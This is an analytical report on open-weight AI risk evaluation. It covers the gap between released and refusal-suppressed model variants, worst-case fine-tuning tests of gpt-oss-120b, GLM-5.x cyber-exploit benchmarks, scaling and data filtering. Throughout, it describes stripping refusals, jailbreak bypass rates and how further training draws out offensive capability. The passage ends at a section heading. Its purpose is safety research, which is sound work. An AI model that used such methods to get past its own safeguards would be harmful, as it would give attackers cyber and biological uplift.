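The share of questions a model answers correctly can't exceed the share it is able to answer correctly or the share it doesn't refuse, which sets the upper limit. When those two shares add up to more than 100%, some questions must fall into both groups, which sets the lower limit. The next table shows these limits for the Llama variants in biology.

| Llama model | Retrained, product | Retrained, range | Edited, product | Edited, range |
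|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.33 | 0.15–0.57 | 0.38 | 0.23–0.56 |
| 3B | 0.47 | 0.37–0.67 | 0.56 | 0.51–0.66 |
| 8B | 0.53 | 0.46–0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72–0.74 |
| 70B (3.3) | 0.64 | 0.60–0.78 | 0.81 | 0.81–0.82 |
| 405B | 0.68 | 0.65–0.80 | – | – |

For the retrained variants, latent capability in biology was at most 0.57 at 1B and at least 0.65 at 405B, so it rose between those sizes whatever the relationship between knowledge and compliance. The same is true in chemistry and cybersecurity. The biology gap also widened regardless, from at most 0.57 at 1B to at least 0.62 at 405B. But the ranges for neighbouring sizes overlap, so the retrained variants don't establish an increase at each step.

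The edited variants comply with nearly every request, so it hardly matters which ones they refuse, and their ranges narrow almost to a single value. The ranges at 3B, 8B and 70B don't overlap, so each of those steps was a real increase on this measure.

The two rates describe different questions, but all of this assumes they describe the same ones. If every model were right half as often on dangerous requests as on the multiple-choice test, all the scores would halve and the growth factor would stay the same. To cancel the growth among the retrained variants, the 405B variant's accuracy would have to fall from 0.85 on the test to 0.41 on dangerous requests while the 1B variant's stayed at 0.57. It is hard to see why the much larger model would lose so much more accuracy.

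### A gap is not a risk

A narrow gap does not show that a model is safe, because a released model that never refuses has a gap of zero, however capable it is.

GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, comes close to this case on some tasks. The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it offensive cybersecurity tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which cites TechCrunch. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cybersecurity test. If someone obtained Claude's weights and suppressed its refusals, its gap on those tasks would probably be large. Ranking the two models by safety gap would therefore make GLM-5.2 look safer, although anyone can download it and use it for such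 tasks without modifying it.

GLM-5.2 is also large and very capable. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives its size as 750 billion parameters, more than any model in the safety-gap study. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that it was the most capable open-weight model at cybersecurity at the time of testing. On AISI's narrower cybersecurity tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026. The gap is therefore not a measure of danger, because it would make GLM-5.2 look harmless despite its size and capability.

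The size of the gap also depends on which requests the testers choose. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of the model on two kinds of cybersecurity request. The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when the testers used publicly known tricks for getting past refusals. But it refused none of 10 longer tasks that required it to develop a working attack on a known software flaw. Its gap could therefore be large on the first set but would be about zero on the second.

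In biology, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models it tested, but much more often than the US models. This result is less extreme than SaferAI's, and the choice of questions may again explain the difference.

When the released model doesn't refuse a set of tasks, its ordinary test score measures what anyone can get from it on those tasks. CAISI used a larger set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and scored models by how far they got towards a full attack. GLM-5.2 completed 21% of the possible steps, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with restricted access. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of the tasks, so altering it to suppress refusals would be unlikely to raise its score much. Its successor, GLM-5.3, also seems to need little alteration. *GLM-5.3 and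 the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

Dombrowski and colleagues measured their gaps only on requests that a safety classifier judged harmful, which are the ones refusal training is most likely to catch. The released models would probably comply more often with tasks that have both innocent and harmful uses, so a test built from those tasks would produce narrower gaps with the same weights.

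## How much capability do tests still miss after refusals are removed?

A refusal-suppressed variant's score is a lower bound on the capability someone could get from the weights. An attacker could also train the model further on a dangerous subject, connect it to tools such as a web browser, or let it work on each problem for much longer. Dombrowski and colleagues' knowledge scores reflect none of this, because the models could not reason before answering, look anything up or try again.

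Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have often drawn previously unseen capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. If tests miss more capability in larger models, comparing models with their refusals suppressed understates how fast dangerous capability grows with size.

### Eliciting a capability and teaching one

Further training can raise a model's score either by eliciting a capability the model already has or by teaching it a new one. Eliciting a capability may take so little data and computing power that an attacker with few resources could do it, while teaching one generally takes more. A test before training may not distinguish the two cases, because a model that doesn't use a capability it has can fail in the same way as a model that lacks it.

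Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to tell them apart by how much information the model absorbs in training. They treat prediction as a form of compression. If a model gives the correct answer a probability *p*, encoding that answer takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is 2 bits at 25%, 1 bit at 50% and almost nothing when the model is nearly certain. The researchers add up the cost of each training answer just before the model learns from it. They then subtract what the same number of new answers would cost the finished model:

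EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here EDL is the excess description length, ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the code lengths of the *n* training answers, and L is the finished model's average code length per new answer.

Suppose models C and D both start at chance on a four-option arithmetic test, and each trains on 100 questions. Model C can already do the arithmetic and only has to learn the test's unusual rule for labelling the options, which it does from the first example. Model D has to learn the arithmetic, so its loss per answer falls steadily from 2 bits to 0.2.

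| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the 100 training answers | 2 + 99 × 0.2 = 21.8 bits | 100 × 1.1 = 110 bits |
| Cost of 100 new answers after training | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| Excess description length | 1.8 bits | 90 bits |

Both models end up giving the right answer a probability of about 87%, but model D has absorbed 50 times as much information.

*Bits That Count* reports experiments in which elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and a single example was often enough to unlock much of what a model could do. Donoway and colleagues report that teaching a model a relevant skill beforehand cut the information it needed for a later task by a factor of 10 to 100. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that adjusting only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters achieved up to half the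 improvement from training the whole model.

Suppressing refusals is probably mostly elicitation, since it barely changes how many questions about hazardous subjects a model answers correctly. Further training on a dangerous subject could involve both elicitation and teaching. EDL might help a developer judge which is happening, but the experiments in *Bits That Count* concern ordinary tasks such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. The theory also covers only training on given answers. Donoway and colleagues have not yet extended it to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts.

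### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss-120b

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They made one variant that refused almost nothing, and "maximised" variants trained to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

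OpenAI wanted to know whether these variants would reach the "High" capability threshold in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers compared the variants with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below the threshold, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

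The next table compares the maximised biology variant with human experts. The baselines come from the paper and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Subject | Expert baseline | Maximised variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | about 20% | Above |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Obscure practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Below |
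| ProtocolQA | Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below |

These baselines set different standards. The 80% baseline is the score of the experts' most common answers. A strong individual expert scores 63%, which all the models beat. The 36.4% baseline, by contrast, is a strong individual's score, at the 80th percentile of 12 scientists with PhDs.

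The released model scored 0.0 on the free-response test because it refused to answer, so testing only the released model would have missed this capability entirely. It seldom refused on the other three tests, so suppressing refusals there could reveal little. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the maximised variant's gains in biology to removing refusals and to web browsing. Much of what a refusal-suppressed variant without tools would have missed was therefore information the model could look up.

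The maximised variant scored one point higher than o3 on the tacit-knowledge test and lower on the other three. On four other tests by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance them.

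The extra training barely improved the model's cybersecurity performance. The researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must exploit a deliberately vulnerable program or system to find a hidden piece of text. They trained the model on 264 challenges and tested it on professional-level ones held out from training. Its score on these rose by less than the margin of error and ended 3 percentage points below o3's. No model completed any of the five attacks on simulated networks without help. The paper reports some success when models received hints, but the model card reports none.

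The released version never refused these tasks, so refusals did not limit its performance. Browsing hardly helped. The maximised variant didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches. Other methods of drawing out capability each added at most four percentage points.

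The model could solve more challenges with repeated attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts may be practical for a well-resourced attacker searching published code for flaws, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

Even this worst-case test may have missed some of the model's capability. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools basic. They also did not try further pretraining, which might have restored knowledge from the hazardous material that OpenAI filtered out of the original data.

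METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the study's methods before the release. OpenAI asked only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and adopted 9 of METR's 17. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent recommendations. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published the scores that would count as High, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came. METR also noted that the threat model left out better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the result.

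OpenAI released two models, with 20.9 billion and 116.8 billion parameters, but made maximised variants of only the larger one, so the study does not show how worst-case capability changes with model size.

The comparison with rival models was also uneven. Wallace and colleagues used prompts to get past the rivals' refusals, but did not train those models further or give them the same tools. The rivals were therefore probably more dangerous than their scores suggest, which supports OpenAI's view that gpt-oss-120b added little. But it also means that the study doesn't establish a worst case for open-weight models as a group. Its cybersecurity results are out of date for the best open-weight models, since GLM-5.2 matched a leading closed model from February 2026 on AISI's narrower tasks.

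### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that the company used refusal-suppressed variants to assess Inkling, its open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, released in July 2026. The company also made such a variant of a smaller model, Inkling-Small.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the variants provided no new help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release and found no capability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow. One of them, FAR.AI, where Dombrowski and colleagues carried out the safety-gap study, covered weapons and cybersecurity.

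Thinking Machines published some results on the released model's safety behaviour, including 98.6% on StrongREJECT and 78.0% on the adversarial part of FORTRESS. But neither document names the dangerous-capability tests or gives scores on them for the released models or the variants, so readers can't calculate a safety gap, compare Inkling with Inkling-Small or check how similar the variants were to other models.

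The company says this work studies worst-case capabilities, but it only describes training the variants to comply with harmful requests. It doesn't mention training them to be better at biology or hacking, which OpenAI did. The results are therefore better read as a lower bound on worst-case capabilities. "No new uplift" is also relative to models that people can already download, so Inkling's variants could have given substantial help and still met that description.

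### Time to work on a problem

A model's score also depends on how much computing it can use during a task, which evaluators usually measure in tokens. With a larger budget, a model can reason for longer, test its work and recover from mistakes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in up to 12 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, allowing 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the test.

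In cybersecurity, tests with small token budgets missed some of what models could do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model completed one simulated corporate network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. An earlier comparison of seven models, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, found that multiplying compute by the same factor added a similar amount of progress each time, with no sign of levelling off.

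The token budget can have a large effect on estimates of capability. AISI estimated that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they succeed as often on tasks that take 14 hours. Newer models generally gained more from the larger budget, so progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster with that budget than with the smaller one.

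AISI also found that larger budgets raised scores by about 25% in software engineering and about 22% on mathematical and academic questions. Extra computing helped less on some tests in medicine and biology. On a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. When Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b answer biology questions several times and took the most common answer, its scores didn't improve. AISI suggests that models gain most where they can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. Tests with small budgets therefore probably miss more capability in cybersecurity than in answering biology questions.

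These results do not show an effect of model size, because the models were all closed and their developers don't publish parameter counts. The newer models may have gained more because they were larger, better trained, or both.

### Does the missed capability grow with model size?

There is little evidence on this question, and the most relevant studies concern mathematics, reasoning and programming, not dangerous tasks. Some suggest that larger models gain more from further training. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, training on 29 worked solutions substantially improved the reasoning of a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, but gave the 1.5B and 7B versions small gains or made them worse. In *Technical Report* (2025), a study of the specialist programming language Q, reinforcement learning usually lowered the 1.5B model's success rate, while larger models improved.

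Larger models may also be easier to adapt. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) found that larger models could learn a mathematical task with fewer parameters changed. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that they used data and computing power more efficiently, though each increase in size helped less than the one before.

Other results suggest that how much a model gains from reinforcement learning depends on what it learned in pretraining. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared models of 1 billion and 4 billion parameters pretrained on the same mix of data. The larger model started out better at mathematics, but reinforcement learning improved it no more than it improved the smaller one. The smaller model gained much more when its pretraining data included additional mathematical material. Four billion parameters is small, so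 these results don't rule out a larger effect of size at 32 billion.

Tools may even narrow the difference between large and small models. The next table shows scores from OpenAI's model card for both gpt-oss models on several harmless tests, with and without tools, at the highest reasoning setting.

| Test | 20b, without → with tools | Gain | 120b, without → with tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
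| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 10.9% → 17.3% | 6.4 | 14.9% → 19.0% | 4.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% → 74.2% | 2.7 | 80.1% → 80.9% | 0.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.7% → 98.7% | 7.0 | 92.5% → 97.9% | 5.4 |
| Codeforces (programming rating) | 2,230 → 2,516 | 286 | 2,463 → 2,622 | 159 |

The smaller model gained more from tools on every test. A browser or a calculator may partly make up for what it lacks, although both models were already close to the maximum on the mathematics test. At the lowest reasoning setting, the larger model gained more on some tests. For example, tools raised its programming rating by 58 points and lowered the smaller model's by 115. The smaller model may need more time to reason before it can use tools well.

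To test this directly, researchers would give several sizes of one model family the same further training, tools and computing budget, then compare each model with its refusal-suppressed variant on hazardous tasks. No published study appears to have done this. Thinking Machines could provide part of the answer, since it has already run the same kinds of test on refusal-suppressed variants of both Inkling models.

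## Is parameter count the right measure of scale?

Dombrowski and colleagues compared models by parameter count, which developers usually publish and anyone can check against the downloaded weights. But developers who build a larger model usually change other things too, especially the amount of computing used in training. Those changes could explain part of the growth in latent capability that appears to come from size.

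### Size and training compute

A common estimate of the computing needed to pretrain a model is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the parameter count and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

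According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta trained the 405B Llama model on 15.6 trillion tokens and the 8B model on about 15 trillion.

| | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Ratio | 51 | 1.04 | 53 |

Both models were trained on about the same amount of text, so compute rose almost exactly in proportion to parameter count. A graph of latent capability against compute would therefore have nearly the same shape as one against parameter count. The 405B model may contain more knowledge because it has more room to store it, or because Meta used 53 times as much compute to train it, and comparing models within one family can't separate these explanations.

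Separating the two requires models of the same size trained on different amounts of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 such models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted a formula to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, and 1.69 is the part of that error that would remain however large the model or its training data. The next table shows the formula's results for two model sizes and two amounts of training text.

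| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Predicted error above 1.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.7 trillion | 8.2 × 10²² | 0.33 |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 0.26 |
| 70 billion | 1.7 trillion | 7.1 × 10²³ | 0.24 |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.17 |

The two models in the middle rows differ almost ninefold in size but take about the same compute to train, and their predicted errors are close. More training can therefore make up for much of a small model's disadvantage in predicting text. The exact figures are unreliable because the formula comes from models with at most 16 billion parameters, trained on far less text than Meta used. Prediction error also doesn't directly measure hazardous knowledge, and no one appears to have run the equivalent experiment on models with refusal suppressed.

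### How Meta made the smallest Llama models

The 1B and 3B Llama models are a further complication because Meta made them by pruning the 8B model, which means removing parts of the network, instead of training them from scratch. Meta then trained the pruned models on up to 9 trillion tokens, partly by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the probabilities that larger models give to each possible next token. The larger models were the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1.

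The formula for compute gives about 6.6 × 10²² operations for the 1B model, which has 1.23 billion parameters. Including the compute used to train its 8B parent raises that total about twelvefold. The 405B model therefore took about 48 times as much compute as the 1B model if the parent is included, and about 570 times as much if it is not.

Because distillation usually improves a small model, the 1B and 3B models are probably more capable than independently trained models of their size. The growth in latent capability between 1B and 405B may therefore understate the effect of scale. Meta also used the 405B model to improve the smaller version 3.1 models during post-training, which would have a similar effect.

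### Different designs

A model with more parameters can take less compute to train than a smaller model from another family. Most of the largest open-weight models of 2026 are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters to process each token. Their training compute depends on the number of active parameters, while the memory they need depends on the total.

Z.ai's GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, and a pretraining set of 28.5 trillion tokens, according to an announcement carried by Business Wire. If the model went through that text once, pretraining took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations. GLM-5 has 1.8 times as many parameters as Llama 405B but, by this estimate, took less than a fifth of the compute. It would therefore rank above Llama 405B under a legal threshold based on parameter count but below it under one based on compute.

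GLM-5's predecessor had 355 billion parameters, 32 billion of them active. GLM-5 has more than twice as many in total, but only a quarter more active ones. Extending the Llama trend to such models requires choosing which count to use. The Llama results don't help with that choice, because every parameter in those Llama models is active.

### GLM-5.3: more capability from the same base

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, about two months after releasing GLM-5.2. The announcement's title included the phrase "Emergent Cyber Capabilities", according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". The company was betting that it could improve coding and cybersecurity without building a larger model, according to Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic,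 Open AI* (2026).

The two models therefore have the same pretraining and the same parameter count, about 753 billion, but Z.ai's own results show how much they differ.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce known software flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Progress towards full attacks on 41 browser flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours | Working attacks, out of 869 tasks | 29 | 105 |
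| ExploitGym, 6 hours | Working attacks, out of 869 tasks | 39 | 130 |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 | Long tasks at a computer's command line | 4.6% | 28.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions | 54.7% | 62.5% |

The gains were largest on tasks with many dependent steps. GLM-5.3 did only slightly better than its predecessor at reproducing flaws, but more than twice as well at exploiting them. Reproducing a flaw may only require making a program crash, which is much easier than building a usable attack. noze notes that CyberGym's search for new flaws produced 759 crashes, but manual checking confirmed only 9 of them as previously unknown vulnerabilities. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets beyond the crash. The Decoder explains that it has five tiers, the highest of which is running any command on the target system.

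The model card describes the test settings for GLM-5.3 but doesn't confirm that GLM-5.2 had the same ones, so some of the difference in scores could come from different settings. Outside tests suggest most of the difference is real. CAISI's score of 21% for GLM-5.2 on browser flaws is close to Z.ai's figure for that model. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

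Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, counted only complete attacks. GLM-5.3 produced full exploits on 4% of their binary-exploitation tasks, which require attacking compiled programs, whereas GLM-5.2 produced none. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 successes for Claude Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in the spring, it restricted access because the model could build such attacks.

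CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September and, as Fasano and colleagues report, judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security company Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, its best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Before this release, the best open-weight models had performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier, by the estimate in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

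This is strong evidence against using parameter count alone to predict dangerous capability. A plot of exploit ability against size in June 2026 would have put a 753B model at GLM-5.2's level, but within two months the same base model, with further training, performed more than twice as well. It also shows that testing a refusal-suppressed variant can miss a lot of capability. GLM-5.2 had refused none of CAISI's browser tasks, so suppressing its refusals would have revealed little of what further training could draw out of the same base.

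The case is limited evidence against parameter count as the measure of scale. Z.ai applied the new post-training to a very large base, and there is no evidence of how much the same training would have helped a model a tenth as large. In the study of reasoning in Qwen2.5 models, a few worked solutions helped the 32B model much more than the 1.5B and 7B ones. Size could determine how much a model gains from such training, even though it doesn't determine whether the developer does the training.

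The word "emergent" also needs some qualification. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The company therefore had reason to expect cyber capability to improve, although it writes that the capability developed faster than it expected as it scaled up post-training.

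Some of the new skill may also have come from other models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that much of Chinese AI developers' apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on the output of stronger models, the scale of those models also contributed to the result. The committee's conclusion is about Chinese developers in general, so it doesn't show where GLM-5.3's abilities came from.

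### Inkling: a larger model that knows more

The two Inkling models allow the opposite comparison, since they differ in size but come from the same developer and were released 15 days apart. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. The smaller model has 276 billion, 12 billion of them active, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). Inkling is about three and a half times as large in both total and active parameters.

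| Test | Task | Inkling-Small | Inkling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | Short factual questions, from memory | 20.6% | 43.9% |
| AA Omniscience | Factual questions, with a penalty for errors | −9.0 | 2.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 89.5% | 87.2% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Tasks at the command line | 64.7% | 63.8% |
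| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 40.1% | 36.5% |
| Tau 3 Banking | Handling bank customers' requests | 15.5% | 23.7% |

Inkling recalled more than twice as many facts as the smaller model, but the smaller model did slightly better on science, programming and puzzles. Inkling did better on the banking test, so a larger model can still have an advantage on some tasks with many steps.

Thinking Machines released the smaller model second and may have improved its post-training by then, which could explain why the smaller model leads on the skill tests. Any such improvement did not make up for its weaker recall. The company doesn't say how many tokens it trained either model on, so Inkling's advantage in recall could come partly from training on more tokens.

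OpenAI's gpt-oss models show a similar difference in recall. The 120b model has 5.6 times as many parameters as the 20b model but only 1.4 times as many active ones (5.1 billion against 3.6 billion). It scored 16.8% on the original SimpleQA test, 2.5 times the 20b model's 6.7%, according to OpenAI's model card. This suggests that recall depends more on total than on active parameters. But the larger model also took nearly ten times as much computing time to train, so compute could again be the cause.

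### Does the pattern hold across developers?

Inkling's two model cards report the same tests for several rival open-weight models, which allows a broader check. GLM-5.2's scores come from Thinking Machines' card for the larger Inkling model, and its parameter count is that of the base model it shares with GLM-5.3.

| Model | Total parameters | SimpleQA Verified | GPQA Diamond | SWE-Bench Verified |
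|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 230 billion | 13.5% | 87.4% | 79.9% |
| Inkling-Small | 276 billion | 20.6% | 89.5% | 80.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 34.1% | 89.4% | 79.0% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 310 billion | 16.1% | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | 26.0% | 89.3% | 76.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 32.4% | 86.7% | 70.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 38.1% | 89.5% | 80.0% |
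| Inkling | 975 billion | 43.9% | 87.2% | 77.6% |

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from −1 (exact opposites) to 1 (identical). Total size has a rank correlation of 0.81 with factual recall, −0.18 with science, and −0.36 with programming. Only the recall correlation is larger than chance would easily produce with eight models. The science scores also all lie within five points of one another, so any effect of size on them would be hard to detect.

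Size leaves much of the variation in recall unexplained. DeepSeek V4 Flash is only 3% larger than Inkling-Small but scored 13.5 points higher, and MiMo V2.5 is larger than both but scored lower. Which text a model is trained on and how often each fact appears during training probably matter a great deal.

Parameter count should have some effect on how much a model knows, because a model stores what it remembers in its parameters and each parameter can hold only so much. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn and so can only be memorised. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, Inkling-Small could hold about 124 gigabytes and Inkling about 439. The experiment's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so these figures are only a rough guide to models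 hundreds of times larger. They are also upper limits, and a developer can use the available space well or badly.

A skill such as debugging a program may need far fewer parameters, because one procedure applies to many cases. That would explain why post-training could double GLM-5.3's exploit score without a larger network, and why a 276B model can match a 975B one at programming.

### Hazardous knowledge and multi-step skill

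The safety-gap study measured knowledge almost exclusively. If recall improves more with model size than skill does, a trend in WMDP accuracy is a poor guide to how the ability to carry out an attack grows with size.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 scored within 1.2 percentage points of each other on WMDP's chemistry questions, although GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at exploiting browser flaws. Knowledge stayed about the same while skill grew, as the distinction between the two predicts. The result offers only limited support, because the best open-weight models all score about the same on those questions and the skill tested was in a different subject.

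Results on WMDP fit less well. gpt-oss-120b, released only a year after Llama 405B, did about as well with less than a third of the parameters. If hazardous knowledge depended on size as strongly as SimpleQA scores seem to, a model that small should have fallen well behind. WMDP scores most likely depend less on size because the test is multiple choice, so a model can often rule out wrong options by reasoning, and because the questions draw on published science that appears many times in training text. SimpleQA tests isolated facts that a model has to recall.

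It is unclear which kind of knowledge an attacker would need. General biology is similar to what WMDP tests, and small models already know a good deal of it. Obscure practical details are more like what SimpleQA tests, and a larger model would probably know more of them.

Web access reduces that advantage. On BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find hard-to-locate information online, Inkling-Small scored 77.4% and Inkling 77.1%. The smaller model also kept its slight lead on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. A small model that searches well may have access to nearly the same information as a large one, except for facts that are missing from the web or hard to find.

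A single score for general capability hides the distinction. It combines the results of many tests, so its meaning depends on which tests are included. On the Artificial Analysis index quoted in the model cards, Inkling scored 41 and Inkling-Small 40, despite the twofold difference in recall. MiniMax M2.7 and Nemotron 3 Ultra both scored 38, although Nemotron is more than twice as large. A forecaster who used the index to predict hazardous knowledge would expect little or no difference within either pair.

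### Smaller models catch up

Any relationship between size and capability also changes over time, because developers learn to get more from each parameter. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) measured this by estimating how large a reference model would have to be to match a given model's scores, then dividing that size by the model's actual size. For the best open-weight models, this ratio doubled about every three and a half months. If that pace continued for a year, a model could match one about 11 times its size from the year before.

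The estimate is based on general tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and developers may have tuned their models for such tests. The WMDP results suggest a slower pace for hazardous knowledge, because gpt-oss-120b matched a model 3.5 times its size from about a year earlier. A smaller model might also have matched it, so 3.5 is a minimum.

At either pace, the Llama curve would soon be out of date. Dombrowski and colleagues compared models from 2024, and a 70-billion-parameter model released in 2026 could have much more latent capability than the 70B models they tested. Across generations, release date may matter as much as size.

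Parameter count is still useful for estimating who can run a model. In its standard format, Inkling needs at least 2 terabytes of memory on specialised chips, while Inkling-Small needs 600 gigabytes. In a compressed format, the smaller model fits on a single high-end chip with 180 gigabytes of memory, and the larger one needs four such chips. When a smaller model gains the skills of a larger one, more people can afford to run and alter it, so greater efficiency can make open release more dangerous even if the most capable models get no better.

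## Can dangerous knowledge be kept out of larger models?

Refusal training leaves most of a model's hazardous knowledge in place. Developers can instead remove hazardous text from the training data so that the model never learns that knowledge. If this works, it lowers the model's latent capability, so someone who suppresses its refusals gains little.

The hypothetical model B from earlier could answer 85% of the questions on a hazardous-knowledge test. The next table shows how its safety gap would change if filtering had cut that to 30% without changing its compliance rates.

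| Version | Effective dangerous capability, suppressed | Effective dangerous capability, released | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Filtered training data (30% accuracy) | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

Filtering narrows the gap by making the altered model less dangerous, whereas laxer refusals narrow it by letting the unaltered model answer more. Even if the model had learned nothing, a gap would remain because the altered version could still guess.

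### Removing whole documents

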